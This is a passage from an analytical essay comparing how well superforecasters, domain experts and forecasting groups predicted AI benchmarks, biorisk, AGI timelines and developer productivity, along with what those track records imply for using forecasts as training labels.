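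The Olympiad result surprised both groups more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that about a 1-in-43 chance, and experts about 1 in 12. Both probabilities were far below one half, so both groups' median dates for the medal must have been later than 2025.

The exact year was partly luck. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies' systems solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. But a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result, because two companies met the standard at the same competition.

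The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four results, in line with Steinhardt's earlier ranking. An oracle trained on the experts' forecasts would still have scored badly on the Olympiad question. Their forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But one bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster, and these four results are no more independent of one another than Hypermind's were.

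### Accurate people, optimistic about the wrong technology

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more of it than they did. This makes their forecasts harder to correct than if they had underestimated every new technology.

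| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The carbon-capture forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. No forecast on the AI benchmarks could be off by nearly as large a factor, because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%.

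Superforecasters were closer on both climate questions, and experts were closer on all four AI questions. Perhaps superforecasters expected new technology in general to advance more slowly than experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen and less accurate for AI. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but it would fit the suspicion of hype that some participants noticed. If so, an oracle could learn from superforecasters a general caution about technology that is right in some fields and wrong in others.

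Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' record in geopolitics therefore did not give them a measurable advantage over experts answering questions in their own fields.

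Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This is some reassurance about the complaints of low effort, because participants would have had trouble beating the public by so much if most of them had answered carelessly.

However, they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

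A rule that always predicts no nuclear attack will score well until an attack happens. The comparison also pools all the resolved questions, so it doesn't show that either rule would have predicted the AI results well. Predicting no change would clearly have failed on MATH, for example. But an oracle's developers can still use the comparison as a test. If a forecaster can't beat a straight-line extrapolation on some class of questions, there is little point in paying for that forecaster's labels on those questions.

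Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the ranking to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The benefit of combining forecasts depends on what kind of error people make. Suppose three people predict benchmark scores of 50, 60 and 70, and the true score is 62. Their errors are 12, 2 and 8, so their average squared error is about 71. The mean and median forecasts are both 60, with a squared error of only 4, because the low and high guesses mostly cancel out.

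If the true score is instead 88, the individual errors are 38, 28 and 18. The average squared error is about 851, and the combined forecast's squared error is 784. Combining the forecasts removes about 67 in both cases, which is the variance of the forecasts. That was nearly all of the error in the first case but is only 8% of it here. Errors from a shared expectation of slow AI progress would likewise remain after averaging.

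### Does accuracy show whom to trust about risk?

The institute had hoped that early results would help settle the argument about long-run risk. If people who made accurate predictions about 2024 also tended to agree about 2100, that would be a reason to give their risk estimates more weight. Developers could use the same approach to label an oracle's training data, by testing forecasters on questions with known answers and having the most accurate forecasters label the questions without them.

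Participants with better short-run accuracy were not consistently more or less worried about long-run risks than the others. The researchers divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The superforecasters gave lower probabilities to both AI progress and AI catastrophe. They were wrong about progress, but the correlations don't support concluding that they must also be wrong about catastrophe. The correlations don't refute that conclusion either, because the accuracy scores combined AI with nuclear weapons, hydrogen and all the other topics, and someone could be good at predicting the price of hydrogen but know little about AI.

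A modest link between general short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk could also have gone undetected, though the results rule out a strong one. A score on a few dozen questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck pushes the measured correlation toward zero. If the true correlation between skill and a risk belief is *r*, and a share *s* of the variation in scores comes from skill, the expected measured correlation is *r*√*s*. With *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.25, it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.15 would be on the edge of statistical significance. It would be even harder to detect among participants who each answered only some of the questions.

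More evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. Several concern AI's wider effects, including the share of US economic output that comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. Others cover global temperature, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. The hydrogen and carbon-capture questions also have 2030 versions. The institute plans to compare each person's accuracy at two years with their accuracy at eight, which would help show whether good short-run forecasters are also accurate over longer periods.

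One of the 2030 questions is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

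## Later expert panels and forecasting groups, 2025 and 2026

The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Many forecasters who answered similar questions in 2025 still underpredicted AI progress, even though they had seen three more years of rapid advances. In one case, they did so on a question that affected their estimate of the risk of a deadly epidemic.

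### A risk estimate that depended on a wrong date

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, released a study of whether large language models (LLMs) might help someone cause an epidemic, summarized in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and the median expert estimate was 0.3%.

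Participants then estimated the same risk assuming that AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026. In one of the thirteen scenarios, AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out why virology experiments have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in that scenario, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

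The median participant did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compared AI with five such teams and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best one in April 2025.

The two risk estimates show how much depended on that date. Suppose one person held both views, and gave a probability *c* to AI matching the virologists by early 2026. Her overall estimate should be an average over the two possibilities:

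0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*,

where *r* is the risk if AI does not match them. Since *r* can't be negative, *c* can be at most 20%. If *c* is 10%, *r* is about 0.17%. The 0.3% estimate therefore only makes sense for someone who thinks the capability will probably not arrive in time. (The medians of a group need not fit together this neatly, but the calculation shows the problem.)

An oracle trained on the 0.3% label would learn a risk five times lower than the 1.5% the same experts gave for the conditions that turned out to hold. The outcome in 2028 would do little to correct this, because such an epidemic is unlikely that year under either estimate. Even over a century, the expected number of epidemics is only 0.3 at the lower rate and 1.5 at the higher one.

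Developers could still be wrong to simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%. The experts may have imagined a world in which AI had also advanced in many other ways, or they may have thought less of the test once AI had passed it. A later survey gives some reason to suspect this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts a very similar question about 2028, some months after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3, but a forecast made on an assumption is not a reliable guide to what forecasters will say when the assumption comes true.

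The estimates also depended on policy. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A label for this question needs to record which of these conditions the forecaster assumed.

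### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys. They included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

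Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and the institute plans to run them for at least three years. For full participation, experts receive $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000. Both can also win prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. For quantities such as benchmark scores, participants usually give a median along with their 25th and 75th percentiles.

LEAP's expert sample is easier to defend than the XPT's convenience sample. The institute invited people from defined groups, such as highly cited AI researchers and staff at leading AI companies, so it could compare respondents with invitees. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Giving them less weight to correct for this did not meaningfully change the results.

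However, LEAP takes much less work than the XPT. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a LEAP survey, or about eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours, although they had many more questions to answer.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves, and where they differed, experts tended to expect slightly more progress. Disagreement within each group was much larger. For example, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. For an oracle's developers, choosing between experts and superforecasters would have mattered less here than choosing which experts to believe.

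The average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best fit a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities. Leaders of AI companies were meanwhile predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Critics later disputed how the institute had described the experts' answers.

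### LEAP forecasts that can already be checked

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
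| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of math problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student several days. The best AI score was 19% when LEAP's experts made their forecasts in 2025. Only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

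Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He says he was unsure whether a recent speedup in AI progress would last, so he made a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that when a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it rather than add a fixed number of points. Going from 19% to 75% takes about two doublings. The median expert expected these to take more than five years, but the first took about six months.

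Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the panel made its forecasts. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% for the end of 2025.

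However, this benchmark has only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant solving five. If its true success rate had been 14%, it would have had about a 5% chance of solving at least five. Many models attempted the problems, so one of them could have been that lucky. But LEAP asked about the best score by any model, so good forecasters should have allowed for such luck.

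Some individual forecasts were much better than the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. An oracle trained on each person's forecast, rather than only on the median, could at least learn that informed people considered fast progress plausible.

The third question uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the system can complete with a given success rate. In the wave that opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

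On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists had expected the horizon to slightly more than double in about eight months, but it doubled in less than three weeks. In October Todd thought his forecast of six hours was on track. The final figure may be rough, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

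Some of LEAP's other forecasts were closer. Todd reports that most forecasters expected workers to use AI in 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Part of that error may have come from the institute's background information, which gave a figure of 2% for late 2024, while a later version of the same source implies about 4.1%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which suggests that they predicted AI's effects on the overall economy better than its scores on hard problems.

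### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, when only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Todd had written in October that AI also seemed to have solved one of the prize problems in September, though mathematicians had not yet formally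 validated that result.

LEAP's question leaves some room for judgment, because a panel of five mathematicians in the relevant field decides whether AI's help was substantial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains this process. The panel would probably say yes for the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If the panel says yes, the 2030 forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the 2027 forecast of 10% gets 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

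This result alone would not show that the experts were biased, and it is not independent of the FrontierMath result. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly and partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. A forecaster who was wrong about the benchmark was therefore likely to be wrong about the prize problems too.

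AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) were closer to LEAP's experts, with a median of December 2035, even though their question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

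### When would AI match the superforecasters?

Superforecasters expected AI to surpass them at forecasting sooner than experts did. ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In the LEAP results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

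The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about this. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the post omitted a passage of the full report in which forecasters disagreed about what beating the benchmark would mean. Many of those who expected an early AI win thought it would come partly from the way ForecastBench works.

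The superforecasters' score comes from a single round of forecasts in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty before comparing them. Many questions are about things like weather, sports and financial data, where an AI's access to data may matter more than judgment. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent expected one to eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance.

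Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint is fair. Predicting that AI will pass a particular test is different from predicting that AI will be better at the skill the test measures. If developers used "2028" to label a question about when AI will forecast better than people, the label would belong to a different question, which the superforecasters had carefully distinguished from that one.

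By July 2026, several leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. AI had been weaker on these questions than on those drawn from regularly updated data. In February, Good Judgment had calculated that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on the platform questions.

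The Forecasting Research Institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's overall result. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would still appear about 41% of the time, so the result is compatible with equal skill but does not prove it. The institute adds that its comparison relies on extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts, which becomes less reliable every year, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

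Even with those caveats, AI seems to have come close to the threshold sooner than any of LEAP's three groups expected. The superforecasters' median was the closest, perhaps because they understood both the skill being tested and the test's weaknesses.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had also come to expect faster AI progress than experts did on some other questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If developers had decided from the XPT to prefer experts' labels on every AI question, they would have chosen the later date for both eight-hour tasks and ForecastBench.

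### How the dates have moved

Groups that specialize in forecasting AI have also changed their dates a great deal. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's dates moved later over the rest of that year. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median from 2028 in April to around 2030 in November. This later date seemed sensible, since Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

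AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change and said they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The most aggressive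 version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as METR's estimate by November 2026.

Lifland's 2021 prediction for MATH was even lower than the Hypermind crowd's. He and his colleagues had since made AI forecasting their main work, but progress still surprised them.

Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Many other people reconsidered their dates that month in response to METR's estimate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Because so many were reacting to the same evidence, their agreement is weaker support for the new dates than it might seem.

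The new dates are still forecasts and could be too early. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In his comparison, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements at 80% success are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

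Other forecasters still expect a much longer wait. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that agreement comes, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone with exactly those beliefs would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40%, and would reach 50% only later. Metaculus forecasters, using another definition, gave a median of 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Developers who collected AGI forecasts as training labels in 2026 could therefore have got dates decades apart, depending on whom they asked and how they defined AGI.

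### Old forecasts as labels

These revisions are a problem for anyone who uses stored forecasts as training data. A label from August 2026 giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 was out of date by November, but the probability alone doesn't show that. If developers record the date of each forecast and the evidence available at the time, the oracle can learn that 50% was a reasonable answer in August without treating it as the current answer. It would still have to work out the November answer itself or wait for people to supply new labels.

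A change in one belief can also make many other labels obsolete. Someone who now expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would probably revise their forecasts about AI-enabled epidemics, unemployment and human extinction. If developers replace only the label for the forecast about AI researchers, the training data will combine a 2026 view of AI progress with older views of its consequences.

Revisions can also reveal bias before a question resolves. Forecasters who use all their information should not expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance, and thinks next year's news has a one-in-four chance of raising this to 50% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, so her forecast is consistent. If she expected the average to be 30%, she should say 30% now. When a group's forecasts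 keep moving in the same direction on many separate questions, the group was probably not adjusting them enough.

LEAP repeats some questions, so its forecasts can be compared over time. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, participants predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger increase may mean they had started too low, but a single surprising year could also explain it.

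The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so the test would not find a steady bias in them. The dates would still have made poor permanent labels, because the group changed them by a year or more in both years.

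## Exercises in which forecasters came closer or overpredicted

Forecasters sometimes expect too much progress, as Hypermind's crowd did on adversarial robustness and the XPT's participants did on carbon capture and renewable hydrogen. Other exercises that covered AI more broadly, or asked how much people gain from using it, produced forecasts that were about right or too high.

### Metaculus's AI tournament

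In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with cash prizes. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used those 69 to look for bias in the forecasts.

He checked where each result fell within Metaculus's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and neither too wide nor too narrow, about a tenth of the results should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. The results fit that pattern closely enough that he found no evidence of overall bias. However, with 69 results, the test usually detects a problem only when the share below some percentile is off by about 16 points. If 60% of results had been above the median forecast instead of 50%,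 the test would probably not have detected the difference.

The overall result also hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, such as the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and the number of new papers in various AI subfields. They slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that. Developers who checked only the overall result might conclude that these forecasts were safe to use as labels, and their oracle would learn these errors.

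Prieto doubts that some of the questions are good measures of AI progress. The supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions measure AI progress most directly, and the forecasters underpredicted on those. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence against a general tendency to underpredict than its overall result suggests.

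The forecasts were also not very accurate. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, where higher is better, a forecast that gives every result in the allowed range equal probability scores zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% scored no better than zero. Forecasters who were too optimistic were often far off. If forecasts are well calibrated, four times as many results should fall between their 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th, but in this tournament more results fell below the 10th than between the two.

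Earlier evidence had pointed slightly toward overprediction. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In a smaller tournament that began in late 2019, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts showed no bias on 34 resolved questions. In July 2021, less than a year before Minerva's result on MATH, an oracle's developers who consulted this record would have had slightly more reason to lower forecasts of AI progress than to raise them.

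### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
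| RE-Bench | Improving machine learning code | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Three benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1.

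Forecasters were very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on the other two benchmarks. Epoch AI initially recorded an OSWorld result of 66.3%, which made the miss on that benchmark look smaller. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores are not strictly comparable.

The biggest miss, 20 points on Cybench, seems to have had two causes. Some forecasters said the benchmark looked hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

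Even the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was around 30% below the result, and the median from those who answered afterward was around 10% too high. The combined forecast was 40%. About a third of the participants had answered before o3, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If more of them had answered early, the combined forecast would probably have been too low.

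About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, averaging about 81%. Five benchmarks in one year are a small test, but these forecasters seem to have judged their uncertainty realistically.

### Who answered, and what they got wrong

The 421 respondents were very different from superforecasters. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, without requiring a forecasting record, although a few had strong ones. Almost three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

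These forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, even though one might expect people with their views to overestimate everything about AI. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the later figure gives $21.8 billion, which would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from forecasters underestimating revenue growth. If developers give every labeler the same outdated background figure, they will put the same error into all the labels.

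Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%. The pattern of errors was almost the reverse of that in the Metaculus tournament, where forecasts were too low on benchmarks and, if anything, slightly too high on economic measures. A correction based on the tournament would have made the forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified and revenue worse.

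The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% each time. Respondents had doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, much as the biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had expected AI to match virologists later than it did.

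People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run views to trust.

### What happened in 2026

The organizers ran another survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and asks about the end of that year. Forecasts by one participant, Ajeya Cotra, give some early indication of how accurate such predictions are. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the 2025 survey, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

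She predicted that in 2026 AI would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then just under five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because progress might have sped up. By early March, her forecast seemed clearly too low.

She also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that she thought it probably would not. In August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. For example, several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, but AI was still far from organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Some tasks were hard to score, and she relied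 partly on AI models to judge them.

In January, several people whose views she respected had told her that these forecasts were probably too bullish. Her 2025 results seemed to support their view, but lowering her forecasts in response would have made most of them less accurate.

### Experts and AI coding tools

The clearest overprediction was of how much AI tools would help programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers. They worked on large software projects they knew well, and each listed tasks they wanted to do anyway. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

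The 34 economics experts expected AI to reduce the time tasks took by 39%, the 54 machine learning experts expected 38%, and the developers expected 24%. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterward, the developers thought AI had reduced their time by 20%.

The experts had detailed information about the study, and METR offered them money for accuracy. Earlier experiments had found that AI saved programmers time, including a 56% speedup on a simple web server. Becker and colleagues point out that such tasks differ from most real software work. The developers in their trial already knew their projects well. The AI was also not very reliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

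The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, so an oracle trained on their forecasts could look quite accurate on task times while giving bad advice about whether to use AI.

All of these forecasts concerned a single result, so the 88 experts' shared error does not count as 88 separate failures. The trial was also small, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 39% increase in time. But even a 2% increase is far from the large savings the experts predicted.

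METR's later work suggests that AI now saves developers time, although it's hard to say how much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

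These estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement and is redesigning the experiment.

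Asking people directly has problems too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and they reported a median speedup of three times. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because they used AI for extra tasks that mattered less. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect.

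METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a newer pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speedup is from one model to another, so it does not directly test the experts' prediction about working with and without AI.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at twice its earlier pace measures yet another quantity, the speed at which a whole company improves its models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Developers would need to label questions about these quantities separately, since forecasters can overpredict one and underpredict another.

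### When the forecasts were closer

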